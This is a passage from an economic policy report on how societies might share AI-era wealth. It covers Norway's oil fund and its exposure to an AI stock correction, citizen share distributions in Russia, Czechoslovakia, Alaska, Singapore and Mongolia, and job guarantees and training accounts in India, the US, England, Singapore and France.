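The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority government needs to pass its budget, attacked the proposed nuclear exception, and only the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. Amnesty International warns in *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that the proposed changes would weaken independent scrutiny and reduce transparency. Its objection about independence is stronger than the one about transparency, because the committee wants the list of excluded companies and the reasons for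 excluding them to stay public. The government has not yet decided which proposals to adopt.

Tollersrud (2026) writes in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that Norway's welfare state has become completely dependent on the fund's returns, and asks whether the country can still afford its ethical principles. This is a mild form of the conflict that critics of American public stakes predict. The state relaxed its rules partly because enforcing them against the largest technology companies would have been expensive. However, it did so through an open vote and a public review, and no minister could simply order the fund's manager to keep a particular share.

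### What a fall in AI shares would cost

Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia are among the fund's largest holdings, according to Lapshin. A 1.5% stake in a company worth $4 trillion would be worth $60 billion, or about 2.6% of the fund. The fund has for some time held slightly less of some large technology companies than its index does, according to CFi.CN's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But its managers have little room to deviate from the index. The fund can't buy into private companies such as OpenAI unless they are about to list on a stock exchange, so it misses part of any gain from AI, as ordinary households do.

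Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates the cost of an "AI correction", in which huge investment in AI fails to raise productivity. In this scenario, investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares. Losses spread beyond technology companies as people feel poorer and spend less. Central banks cut interest rates, which makes existing bonds more valuable.

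| Holdings at the end of 2025 | Value (billion kroner) | Change | Gain or loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and renewable energy | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash and currency positions | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

This would be worse than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, in which today's fund would lose about 30%. In August 2026 the German broadcaster DW put the loss at only 18%, but that figure probably comes from the previous year's test, which used a milder scenario. The managers consider the new scenario unlikely. They estimate that the fund would lose slightly more, about 37%, if the world economy split into rival blocs.

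After an AI correction the fund would hold about 13,850 billion kroner, and 3% of that is 415 billion. The state had planned to spend 579 billion from the fund in 2026, so following the 3% rule strictly would mean finding 164 billion elsewhere, nearly 8% of its budget. The rule allows the state to adjust gradually, but every year of higher spending would leave the fund smaller. In an August speech the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the whole fund could disappear in a global collapse, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG could ‘disappear’ if market collapses*.

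A fund that held only AI companies would do worse in the same scenario. It would have no bonds to soften the loss, and AI shares would probably fall by more than 53%, which is an average that includes banks, supermarkets and drug companies. Even a 53% fall would cost Sanders's proposed fund $3.7 trillion.

### Equal incomes and unequal wealth

Norway's incomes are among the most equal in the world, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 after taxes and benefits. Private wealth is much less equal. The richest tenth of households own about half of it but receive only about a fifth of disposable income.

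The fund can narrow income gaps because its money reaches people through pensions, benefits and lower taxes. It also pays for hospitals and schools, which the usual income statistics leave out. If one family of four has 500,000 kroner a year after tax and another has 2 million, the second can consume 4 times as much as the first. If each also uses public services worth 434,000 kroner, which is four people's share of the 2027 spending, the ratio falls to 2.6.

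None of this gives the poorer family any property. The richer one can still save more each year and buy shares with the savings. Good public services may even widen the gap in private wealth, because people who expect a decent pension and free university have less reason to save, and those with little money to spare are the most likely to stop saving.

Wealth in Norway looks more equal if the fund is counted as everyone's property. If private wealth were as large as the fund, and each person owned an equal part of the fund, the richest tenth, who hold half of private wealth, would hold 30% of the combined total. But a resident can't sell her part, borrow against it or leave it to her children, and she loses its benefits if she moves abroad.

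Denmark, Sweden and Finland have income distributions fairly similar to Norway's without a fund like it, mainly because of their wage bargaining, taxes and welfare benefits, so the fund is not a good explanation for Norway's equal incomes. It does help Norway pay for its welfare state, and it would matter more if AI reduced the revenue from taxes on wages.

### Alberta's fund stopped growing

The Canadian province of Alberta set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, twenty years before Norway made its first deposit. Like Norway, Alberta owned most of its oil. At first it saved 30% of its oil and gas revenue, but it halved the rate in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after the oil price collapsed. For years it also spent most of the fund's investment income.

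In 2025 Alberta's Heritage Fund held about 30 billion Canadian dollars, or roughly US$4,300 per resident. That is about 1% of what Norway's fund holds per resident. Alberta plans to increase its fund to 250 billion Canadian dollars by 2050.

Alberta set aside part of its oil revenue and spent the rest, so in a bad year it could balance the budget by skipping a deposit. Norway deposits all of its oil revenue and limits withdrawals, so voters and opposition parties can see any overspending as a withdrawal above 3%.

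Norway also kept taxes high, including a 25% tax on most purchases, while Alberta has no provincial sales tax and used oil money to fill the gap. In 2006, Alberta sent every resident 400 Canadian dollars instead of saving a large surplus. Its early investments included projects and companies at home, which Norway's fund isn't allowed to buy. Alberta's experience shows that owning the oil isn't enough to build a large fund, but comparing two places can't show which difference mattered most, and a province has less control over its economy than a country does.

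### The oil had no private owner

Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea in 1963, eight years before production began. Oil companies operated under licences on the state's terms, and no private owner had to give up property. Norway raised the companies' taxes sharply in 1975, after the oil price soared. They objected but stayed, because they could not move the oil fields to another country.

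AI companies belong to founders, employees and investors, who paid for their shares or worked for them. A government that wants a large stake has to take it, negotiate for it or buy it. Unlike oil fields, researchers and models can move to another country. A profit tax like Norway's would also raise little for now, because many AI companies don't make a profit.

Norway bought its shares in Nvidia and Microsoft on the stock market. Other governments could do the same without taking anything from the companies' owners, but a country without oil would have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing.

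## Countries that handed shares to their citizens

Some governments have given shares directly to people, and the results depended heavily on whether the recipients could sell them. By contrast, Norway's residents benefit from a public fund and Alaska's get a dividend from one, but neither group owns individual stakes that they could sell.

### Vouchers in Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian state owned most of the economy and wanted to privatise it quickly. From October 1992 the government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange the voucher for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it.

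The price of a Russian voucher swung widely. It was nearly 50,000 roubles on 25 March 1994 and 20,000 by 1 June, or very roughly $28 and $10 (The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*). At those prices, the nearly 150 million vouchers, which could be exchanged for a large part of Russian industry, were worth between $1.5 billion and $4 billion in total. Few people could tell what a voucher would buy, and many needed money at once. Some sold theirs for pennies, vodka or flour, according to The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011). In a poll near the end of the scheme, 12% of Russians had done nothing with their vouchers and another 12% had given them away (The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*).

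About 500 active funds in Russia collected 23.2% of all vouchers, and the five largest held about 27% of those, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. Some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the proceeds. Even the honest funds ended up with only roughly 6% of the privatised companies, about a quarter of their share of the vouchers.

Most of the shares went to the companies' own managers and workers, who in most firms could buy a 51% stake on favourable terms before outsiders could bid. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and concluded that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated. Managers were well placed to buy or control their workers' shares.

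*Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) called privatisation the country's most successful reform, though Boycko worked at the Russian Privatization Center and so was partly judging his own side's work. According to a later World Bank assessment, a slower approach might have left insiders with less, but the former Soviet countries that tried to manage without much change of ownership had no great success either. Vouchers don't explain all of Russia's later inequality, because many of the largest fortunes came from separate auctions in 1995, when banks obtained the state's stakes in oil and metals companies cheaply.

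### Bidding points in Czechoslovakia

In Czechoslovakia any adult could pay 1,000 crowns, about $34, for 1,000 points and use them to bid for shares in 1,491 companies. The government urged people to become owners, but by the end of 1991 fewer than a million had registered. In January 1992 the Harvard Fund, a private company with no link to the university, promised to buy people's shares back after a year for ten times the fee. Other funds copied the offer, and registrations surged, as *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* describes. The promise of cash persuaded millions of people to register, and about 8.5 million eventually took part.

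The funds gathered roughly 70% of the points in the first round of privatisation. The government had encouraged them because thousands of small shareholders could not have supervised a company's managers. It also barred funds run by the same management company from together owning more than 20% of a firm, but many funds later became holding companies, which the rule did not cover.

Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, found that ownership became more concentrated between 1996 and 1999 among every type of owner except banks. According to Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, the largest shareholder was usually decisive by then, although concentration alone did not explain how well a company performed. The plan had been to make citizens the owners, but within a few years they had little say, though the companies may have needed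 a strong owner.

People who kept their fund shares were not clearly better off than those who sold. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, which covers both countries, concludes that the funds failed either to increase the value of their holdings or to pass on the gains, and that dividends were extremely low. Selling was often reasonable for a family that needed money in 1993.

### Alaska Native corporations

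In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by making them shareholders. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act provided $962.5 million. It also set up twelve for-profit regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, which could select about 40 million acres of land (Schutt 2016, *ANCSA Section 7(i)*). Each Native who enrolled received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also received village shares. Natives living outside Alaska could join a thirteenth corporation, which received money but no land.

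Holders can leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, but they cannot sell them. Congress originally meant the ban to end after twenty years. Many Natives feared that outsiders would then buy the companies and their land, and in 1988 Congress extended the ban until a corporation's own shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has done so.

The ban has kept ownership among Natives, but payments have been unequal. In 2000 Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the Anchorage area, paid $50,000 to each holder of 100 shares after a profitable telecommunications investment. The thirteenth corporation has been insolvent since 2007, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

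Congress had expected some regions to have more valuable timber and minerals than others, so it required each corporation to share 70% of its income from them among all twelve, in proportion to how many shareholders each has. If a corporation with a tenth of the shareholders earns $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and gets back $7 million of the shared part, and the other eleven divide $63 million. The rule doesn't cover profits from other businesses, such as the Cook Inlet investment.

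The Act gave nothing to anyone born after 18 December 1971. A person born the next day is now 54, and has shares only if a relative passed some on or the corporation later issued new ones. By the time of a GAO review numbered for 2013, shareholders of five of the thirteen corporations had voted to admit younger Natives. Admitting them reduces existing shareholders' dividends. If a corporation distributes $10 million among 10,000 people and admits 10,000 descendants on equal terms, each person's dividend falls from $1,000 to $500. Some corporations offset part of the loss by paying original shareholders extra "Elder dividends", according to Alaska Business' *Alaska Native Special Section*.

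### Two Singaporean schemes

In November 2001, during a recession, Singapore gave its citizens New Singapore Shares worth one Singapore dollar each. Each person received between 200 and 1,700, with more for people on low incomes. The shares paid at least 3% a year plus the growth rate of the economy (Hu 2001, *Opening Remarks By The Minister For Finance, Dr Richard Hu*). Despite the name, they were closer to savings bonds, since they were not stakes in a company and holders could only sell them back to the state, up to half in the first year and all of them after that.

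People cashed in their shares quickly. More than 750,000 had applied by 1 November 2002, the day the limit on cashing in ended, according to Hwang's *New Singapore Shares*. By 18 November the government had paid out S$1.25 billion on 1.13 million applications (Taipei Times, 2002), though the number of sellers is lower because one person could apply several times. The payout was 46% of the S$2.7 billion the scheme cost, and probably a larger fraction of what people held. The S$2.7 billion must include future dividends, because allotments averaged at most about S$1,070 and there were little more than two million adult citizens. One woman used her 300 shares, which would have earned her S$9 in a year at 3%, to pay mobile phone bills.

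In 1993 and 1996, Singaporeans could use their compulsory pension savings to buy discounted shares in the telephone company Singtel. Holders who sold could take the proceeds in cash only if they had set aside a full retirement sum at age 55 (Lang 2026, *Transfer of Singtel Special Discounted Shares*). The government waived this condition in 2026, and by November only 34% of the 615,000 holders had sold (Lim 2026, *Around two-thirds of Singtel SDS holders choose to hold their shares*).

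The median holder had paid about S$2,000, owned shares worth S$6,800 and had already received about S$5,000 in dividends, according to the CPF Board's *Singtel Group Initiates Exercise to Transfer Singtel Special Discounted Shares* (2026). These holders were all over 50, had chosen to buy, and were not in a recession, so the long lock was only one of several differences. Still, this is the best evidence here that many people will keep a share they could sell, once it has paid them dividends for years.

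### Mongolia's coal shares

In Mongolia's 2008 election, the main parties competed to promise voters the most cash. The winners replaced part of that cash with shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the state company that mines one of the world's largest coking coal deposits. Each citizen received 536 shares in 2011, and the total rose to 1,072 in 2012. According to *Altankhuyag* (2011), people could not sell them until the railway, roads and power supply were ready and the share price had stabilized.

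| Year | What a holder of 1,072 shares could receive |
|---|---|
| 2012 | An offer from the state to buy them for 1 million tugrik, then about $760 |
| 2019 | The first dividend |
| 2024 | 285,000 tugrik before tax, about $80 |
| 2025 | 285,000 tugrik before tax, about $80 |
| 2026 | 70,000 tugrik before tax, about $20 |
| 2027 | A stock exchange listing, if the plan holds, and the right to sell to anyone |

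The company ran losses until 2017, according to gogo.mn's *Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi to pay dividends within this quarter*. The figure for the 2026 payment is from Oyun-Erdene (2026), *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*. The figures for the payments in 2024 and 2025 are from AKIpress' *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April* (2024) and the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025). Owning shares in a single coal company carries the risk that its dividend will fall by three-quarters in a year.

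The 2012 offer to buy shares back for cash came weeks before an election. According to a press report reposted by assa.mn, more than half the country chose the cash, at a cost of about $1 billion, or a tenth of GDP. Most of those sales cannot have gone through, because the 2026 dividend was enough to pay about three million full holdings. МҮОНРТ's *Ж.Амарсайхан* (2026), an interview from the public broadcaster, mentions only elderly and disabled people as sellers.

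Those sellers have probably done better so far than the people who kept their shares. At the official value of 936 tugrik a share, the 1,072 shares are still worth about a million tugrik, but that is now only $290. The last three dividends add about $185. If the prime minister reaches his target of 3,000 tugrik a share, which he gave in МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (2026), the people who kept their shares will come out ahead.

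Until June 2026, holders could not pass on their shares when they died. More than 135,000 had died by then, and their heirs can now claim the shares.

When the government asked Mongolians in February 2025 how they wanted to receive their dividends, 243,000 of the first 256,000 to answer chose to have the cash deposited in their bank accounts and 12,000 chose a savings fund, according to gogo.mn (2025). Between 2010 and 2012, years before the first dividend, Mongolia also paid every citizen cash from mineral revenue. On the blog Devpolicy, Ying Yeung and Stephen Howes report that these payments significantly reduced poverty and inequality, but that politicians promised more than the mines earned and the state had to borrow.

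### How the schemes differed

| Scheme | May holders sell? | Does it pay income soon? | Is it spread over many companies? | Who votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vouchers | Yes, from the first day | Rarely | Only through a fund | Mostly managers and workers |
| Czechoslovak points | Yes, once they become shares | Very little | Through a fund, or by bidding widely | Fund managers, then large owners |
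| Alaska Native shares | No | Depends on the corporation | No, apart from the shared timber and mineral income | The holders |
| New Singapore Shares | Only to the state | Yes, 3% or more | Tied to the whole economy | Nobody |
| Singtel shares | Yes, with limits on taking cash | Yes | No | The holders, through the pension board |
| Tavan Tolgoi shares | Not yet | After eight years | No | Mainly the state, which owns most of the company |

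None of these governments gave people a share of a broad index that paid dividends from the first year. A public fund of listed companies could offer roughly that. Income alone would not stop people from selling, as the New Singapore Shares show, because a 3% return is worth little to someone with unpaid bills.

### Selling a share for one year's dividend

Suppose a village has 100 people, and each receives one share that will pay $1,000 a year. Sixty of them are in debt, thirty get by and ten have savings. An investor content with a 5% return would pay $20,000 for a reliable $1,000 a year. But the first dividend is some way off, nobody is sure it will come, and the ten savers are the only buyers, so the sixty people in debt sell their shares for $1,000 each.

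| Group | People | Shares each afterwards | Yearly dividend each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| People who kept their share | 30 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Buyers | 10 | 7 | $7,000 |

A tenth of the village now owns 70% of the shares. Each buyer spent $6,000 and earns it back from the first dividend. The Gini coefficient for dividend income has risen from 0 to 0.78.

At the full price of $20,000, the shares would still end up with whoever could afford them, but each seller would receive the equivalent of twenty years of dividends. The sellers in the village lose mainly because the price is so low. A government can improve the price by handing out shares that already trade on a stock exchange, such as those of many large technology companies. People would still spend the proceeds, though. In an economy with little paid work, more households would be short of cash, and a family that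 had sold its shares would have no wages to fall back on.

### Limits on selling

A ban on selling prevents all this, and the model by Growiec and colleagues depends on one. But a share that its holder cannot sell or borrow against looks to her much like a state pension. She also cannot respond to bad management by selling, as an ordinary shareholder can. The owners of the thirteenth Native corporation could not sell their shares as it failed.

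The main remaining differences are inheritance and control. Inheritance soon makes holdings unequal, because some people inherit shares from several relatives and others from none. If the state cancels each share at death and issues one to every newborn, it has created a basic income that rises and falls with company profits. Control is a more lasting difference. Alaska's governor could halve the state's dividend in 2016, but he had no such power over payments from the Native corporations, which are set by directors whom the shareholders elect.

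Governments can limit sales without banning them. Singapore let people sell no more than half their shares in the first year, but this only delayed the selling. A slower limit would hold people back longer. If people could sell only 5% of their remaining shares each year, those who sold the maximum would still have about 36% after twenty years. An age limit works like the locks on Oklahoma's children's accounts and the federal Trump Accounts, and has the same weakness. Mongolia barred sales until a railway was working and a price was settled. This protected people from selling too cheaply but let politicians decide the date, and they have so far taken 15 years.

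The state could also be the only permitted buyer, as it was for the New Singapore Shares. This would prevent private investors from accumulating the shares and let the state reissue them to the next generation. But people sell at the same time, usually in a recession, when the state is also short of money. If one American in ten cashed in an equal share of Senator Sanders's proposed fund in the same year, the fund would need $700 billion, twice its yearly payout, and would probably have to sell shares in a falling market to raise the money.

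## National rights to work and to training

A government distributes shares once, but it has to honour a right to work or training every year for everyone who claims it. The Austrian and American pilot job programmes ranged from a few dozen people to 76,000, but India has promised work throughout its countryside, and France, Singapore and England have promised training money to most adults.

### India's hundred days

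India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 gave every rural household a right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Any adult could apply, and the local authority had 15 days to provide work, such as digging ponds or building roads. If it did not, the state owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. About 58 million households took part in 2024–25.

Those households worked about 50 days on average, and only about 7% reached the full 100. Some did not want more work, but many could not get it. Puja Dutta and colleagues at the World Bank estimated from a 2009–10 survey that 44% of the rural households that wanted work under the Act got none. Unmet demand was highest in some of the poorest states. Officials also had a reason not to record requests they could not meet, because doing so could lead to a claim for the allowance.

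Wages often came late as well. The law required payment within 15 days, but Rajendran Narayanan and colleagues examined more than nine million payments from 2016–17 and found that only 21% arrived on time. A labourer without savings can't wait two months for her pay, so she may take a lower-paid farm job that pays her the same evening.

In 2022 the central government stopped sending money to West Bengal, which it accused of misusing the funds. There was almost no guaranteed work there for more than three years, although the Act still applied and the workers had done nothing wrong.

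### What prompt payment did in Andhra Pradesh

Around 2010 the government of Andhra Pradesh began replacing the old payment system with biometric cards. A worker could collect her wages in her own village by putting a finger on a reader. The cards did not change the wage or the number of days of work on offer.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar used the rollout as an experiment in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*. A lottery decided which of 157 subdistricts, each with about 60,000 people, got the cards first. The last 45, which waited about two years, served as the comparison group. In a related paper, they reported that payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, and that the time recipients saved was worth as much as the cards cost.

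The reform raised the earnings of the programme's beneficiary households by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. In a 2016 draft, Muralidharan and colleagues had estimated smaller effects, of 12.7% and 17.2%, and noted that the state had not spent more on the programme.

Only 14% of the extra income came from guaranteed work. Most of the rest came from private employers, who paid higher wages and hired more people. Wages rose because labourers could turn down bad offers from landowners once guaranteed work paid reliably. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the lowest wage people would accept went up.

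The rise in hiring is more surprising, since employers usually hire fewer people when wages rise. It probably happens because a few landowners dominate hiring in many villages. Suppose a landowner employs ten people at 100 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come only for 110. If he must pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs him 210 rupees a day, which is her own 110 plus 10 more for each of the others. If her work is worth 180 rupees, he does not hire her. But if the public programme reliably pays 120, he has to pay everyone 120 whether or not he hires her. She then adds only 120 to his costs, so he takes her on.

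The evidence fits this account. Employment rose more in villages where fewer people owned the land, and the returns to owning land fell. If the ponds and roads had only made farms more productive, landowners should have gained too. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* adds that landholders strongly opposed the programme when it began.

A study of only the programme's own wages would have missed most of the benefit. But public work doesn't increase private employment everywhere. The Ethiopian government introduced public works in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Addis Ababa first, and participants did less private work. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Imbert and Mejia-Mantilla, 2021) uses a model to estimate that the full programme raised private wages in the city by 18.6%, because employers had fewer workers to choose from.

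This route to higher incomes depends on employers needing workers. A landowner has no reason to match the public wage if a harvesting robot costs less than 120 rupees a day. After widespread automation, a job guarantee might therefore raise incomes by little more than the wages it pays, which were a small part of the gain in Andhra Pradesh.

### The law that replaced the guarantee

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2005 Act with the VB-G RAM G Act, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It raises the yearly guarantee from 100 days of work to 125. According to IANS's *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026), no state may pay less than 300 rupees a day, and the national average wage rose by about 10% to 327.4 rupees. A household that works all 125 days at that wage earns about 41,000 rupees, or somewhat more than $400.

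The longer guarantee makes no difference to a household that could get only 50 days of work under the old law. The change in who pays may matter more. The central government used to pay all the wages of unskilled workers and most of the cost of materials. According to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, it now pays 60% in most states, and the state pays the other 40%. The central government also sets each state's allocation in advance, and a state that provides more work than the allocation covers must pay for the excess itself.

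*VB G RAM G* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the states' bill is set to rise fourfold to 353 billion rupees, and that a few states will have to spend 5 to 24 times as much as before. Campaigners for the old law estimate that states could end up paying nearly 90% of the cost (Nitnaware (2026), in *States may have to bear up to 90% of VB-GRAMG cost*). Their figure assumes that states provide the full 125 days, which few are likely to do. Under the new arrangement, a state pays the full cost of each day of work beyond its allocation, so a poor state has a strong reason to turn people away.

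The money set aside so far also falls well short of the promise. The central government has made an interim allocation of 957 billion rupees, about $10 billion, according to The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force* (2026). Together with the states' 353 billion rupees, that would pay 32 million households for 125 days of work at the average wage, if none of it were spent on materials or staff. Nearly twice as many households worked under the old law in 2024–25.

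The new law also requires states to suspend the work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labour. In those weeks labourers benefit most from being able to refuse a low offer, so if the analysis of Andhra Pradesh is right, the pause will weaken the programme's effect on private wages.

It is too early to judge the results. The central government sent states a first instalment of 259 billion rupees within a week of the start, according to India Education Diary's *Shivraj Singh Chouhan Releases First Installment of ₹25,863 Crore to States* (2026). The rural development minister said his priority was that "no eligible rural worker remains without work even for a single day". The results can be judged by how many households ask for work, how many get it and how soon they are paid. Sangeetha G notes that bad weather could push more people to apply this year.

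### Argentina's emergency programme and the American estimates

Argentina showed how fast a government can create public jobs. In 2002, after its economy collapsed, it launched Jefes y Jefas de Hogar, which paid unemployed heads of household with children 150 pesos a month (then about $50) for at least 20 hours of work or training a week. Within about a year, roughly two million people were taking part, most of them women. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that the programme cut the unemployment rate by about 2.5 percentage points and reduced extreme poverty. About half of the participants would otherwise not have been looking for work. Many participants did not meet the official conditions, while some families who did got nothing. The government stopped taking new applications after a few months, so the guarantee covered only people who had applied in time.

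The women who came forward for work in Argentina had not been counted as unemployed. A job guarantee in the United States could also draw people missing from the unemployment figures, so its cost is hard to predict. Supporters published several estimates in 2017 and 2018.

| Estimate | People employed | Pay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress (2017) | 4.4 million | $15 an hour plus payroll taxes | $158 billion |
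| Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton (2018) | 9.7 million | About $32,500 a year on average, plus benefits | $543 billion |
| Randall Wray and colleagues (2018) | Up to about 15 million | $15 an hour plus benefits | Roughly 1% to 1.5% of GDP, after savings |

The Center for American Progress wanted enough jobs to return employment among workers without a degree to its 2000 level. Paul and colleagues counted the unemployed and many part-time workers who want full-time jobs, and allowed $55,820 per job for wages, benefits, materials and supervision. Wray and colleagues expected the most participants but reported the cost after subtracting the government's savings on benefits and gains in tax revenue. They also assumed that participants' spending would create several million private jobs.

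Critics such as Brian Riedl of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that the program would cost far more than $543 billion, because people in worse-paid private jobs would apply too. At $55,820 each, 20 million of them would add $1.1 trillion a year. Experience in Andhra Pradesh suggests that many employers would instead raise pay to keep their staff, which would cost the government nothing directly. Employers with thin profits, such as small restaurants, might be unable to raise pay. No American experiment has measured how many adults would switch.

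All of these estimates are for an economy with low unemployment. If automation put a quarter of the 160 million American workers out of a job and all 40 million took a guaranteed one, the bill would be about $2.2 trillion a year at the same cost per job. That is nearly 11% of 2018 GDP, about the share needed to pay every adult $12,000 a year in cash. The guarantee would pay much more per person, but only to those 40 million people.

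### Training accounts in England, Singapore and France

A state can set up training accounts more easily than jobs because it only has to transfer money, while course providers deliver the training. This arrangement has also led to a lot of fraud.

England opened Individual Learning Accounts to everyone aged 19 or over in September 2000. The first million users got £150 towards a course if they paid at least £25 themselves, and later users got a discount. Within 14 months people had opened 2.6 million accounts. The scheme cost £273 million against a budget of £199 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Individual Learning Accounts* (2002).

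The Department for Education had decided not to check the quality of providers, because it expected competition to drive out the bad ones. But customers who paid £25 for a £175 course had little reason to complain, and others didn't know they had an account, because providers had opened it in their name and claimed the money. Thirteen providers each registered more than 10,000 account holders, more than the number of part-time students at four-fifths of England's further education colleges, and nobody at the department noticed. The education secretary closed the scheme overnight in November 2001, after allegations that someone was selling account numbers. The auditors later put fraudulent and irregular payments at about £97 million, more than a third of everything spent (the National Audit Office's *Department for Education and Skills Resource Account 2001-02*).

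Earlier local pilots had avoided much of this. They mostly used providers the organisers already knew, and some checked applicants' National Insurance numbers. The England-wide scheme offered the same £150 without these checks.

Much of the money also went to people who did not need it. Two-fifths of users had a degree-level qualification or higher, and only 16% had no qualifications. About half said they could have paid for the course without the account. Separate community projects were better targeted, as a quarter of their users had no qualifications and three-quarters could not otherwise have paid. But the projects signed up only 3,279 people against a target of 11,100, because persuading people who had disliked school took a lot of staff time.

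Since 2016 every Singaporean citizen aged 25 or over has had S$500 of SkillsFuture Credit to spend on approved courses. In 2017 the government asked about 4,400 people to return a total of S$2.2 million claimed for courses they had not attended, and it tightened the claims process. About 260,000 people used the credit in 2024, roughly one in ten of those eligible, but that figure does not show whether the credit raised anyone's pay. The government gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000 that year, which they could spend only on courses with closer links to employment. It evidently concluded that letting people choose any approved course was not enough to help them change careers.

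France's personal training account is the largest of the three. Since 2019 an employee who works at least half-time has received €500 a year, up to a total of €5,000, and low-skilled workers have received €800 a year, up to a total of €8,000. Account holders choose and buy courses through a government app. In 2025 people bought 1.34 million courses for €2.38 billion, an average of €1,777 each, according to Caisse des Dépôts (2025), the public bank that runs the app.

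| Scheme | What each person gets | Use | Known or estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2000–01 | Up to £150 at first, then discounts | 1.5 million accounts in 14 months | About £97 million, including irregular payments |
| Singapore, since 2016 | S$500, plus later top-ups | 260,000 people in 2024 | S$2.2 million in false claims found in 2017 |
| France, since 2019 | €500 or €800 a year | 1.34 million courses in 2025 | €43 million to €250 million a year |

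The French fraud estimates come from *Rapport d'information sur la régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), a report to the French Senate. Some providers paid account holders a kickback for signing up to courses that did not exist, and others stole identities or sold language courses for far more than they cost. Since 2022 France has required a secure login, banned cold calls to account holders and made providers obtain a quality certificate. The number of providers on the app has fallen from more than 20,000 to about 14,000, and Capus thinks many fraudsters have moved to apprenticeship subsidies.

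### Who uses the French account and what they gain

The account reaches ordinary workers better than the English one did. In 2025, 43% of French users were looking for work, 79% were not managers and 58% had no qualification above the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school. The choice of courses is a bigger problem than who uses the account. The most popular by far was the ordinary driving licence, with nearly 300,000 purchases worth €331 million. The skills assessment, in which an adviser helps someone plan a career, was second. Only 17% of courses led to a full vocational or academic qualification.

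A driving licence can be the most useful training for someone who lives 20 kilometres from the nearest warehouse job. But 71% of people who used their training account for one mentioned everyday life among their reasons, and 49% mentioned leisure. A fifth of all account users had no career goal, according to a 2023 labour ministry survey that Capus cites.

There is little evidence on how the training affects careers. In that survey, 35% of job seekers had a job eight or nine months after their course, but nobody knows how many would have found one anyway. Of the people who finished a course in November 2021, 15% said it had helped them find work. The share was 27% among those who had been looking for a job when they enrolled. Of the people who enrol, 57% obtain the certificate they were aiming for, and most of the others drop out. Safety courses, which employers often require, have a pass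 rate of 91%, compared with 39% for languages and office software.

Before 2024 most users paid nothing. The account covered the whole cost for 84% of those who started a course in September 2022, according to Dares (2025), the labour ministry's research department. In May 2024 the government introduced a charge of €100 per course, from which job seekers are exempt. The number of users fell by 15.8% over the following year. The charge saved €191 million in its first year and discouraged some casual use, but the share of users without a qualification above the baccalauréat also fell, from 62% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Capus isn't sure the charge caused this, though it's plausible, since €100 is a bigger obstacle to a cleaner than to an engineer.

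In February 2026 the government tightened the rules further. It capped what an account can pay towards many courses at €1,500, and stopped paying for ordinary driving licences unless the learner is unemployed or someone else contributes. Monthly purchases fell from 78,128 in February to 16,769 in March, partly because people had rushed to buy courses before the rules changed. Together, the restrictions since 2024 should save about €950 million a year.

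French workers hold €89.4 billion in unspent training rights, and neither the bank that runs the app nor the agency that funds it has reserves to match. The system is affordable because only about 3% of account holders use their account in a year. Capus estimates that each additional percentage point would cost €850 million. If AI put millions of French office workers out of work, many would try to use their accounts in the same year, while the state was losing tax revenue. The government would then probably tighten the rules again, as it did in 2024 and 2026 for budget reasons.

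India and England show that the value of a right depends on how well it is administered. Better payment raised incomes in Andhra Pradesh under an unchanged law, and England's learning accounts failed mainly because nobody checked the providers. Good administration may not be enough, since France has greatly improved its controls and still can't show that the courses people choose lead to better jobs. Capus wants employers, regions and industry bodies to add money for courses they need. They now supply only about 4% of the funding, although the courses that employers help pay for more often lead to a full qualification.

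### Retraining after foreign competition

French account holders choose their own training, and most have jobs or recently had one. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme, served workers whose employers had lost business to imports or moved production abroad, a group much more like the people AI might displace. TAA paid for up to about three years of training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied.

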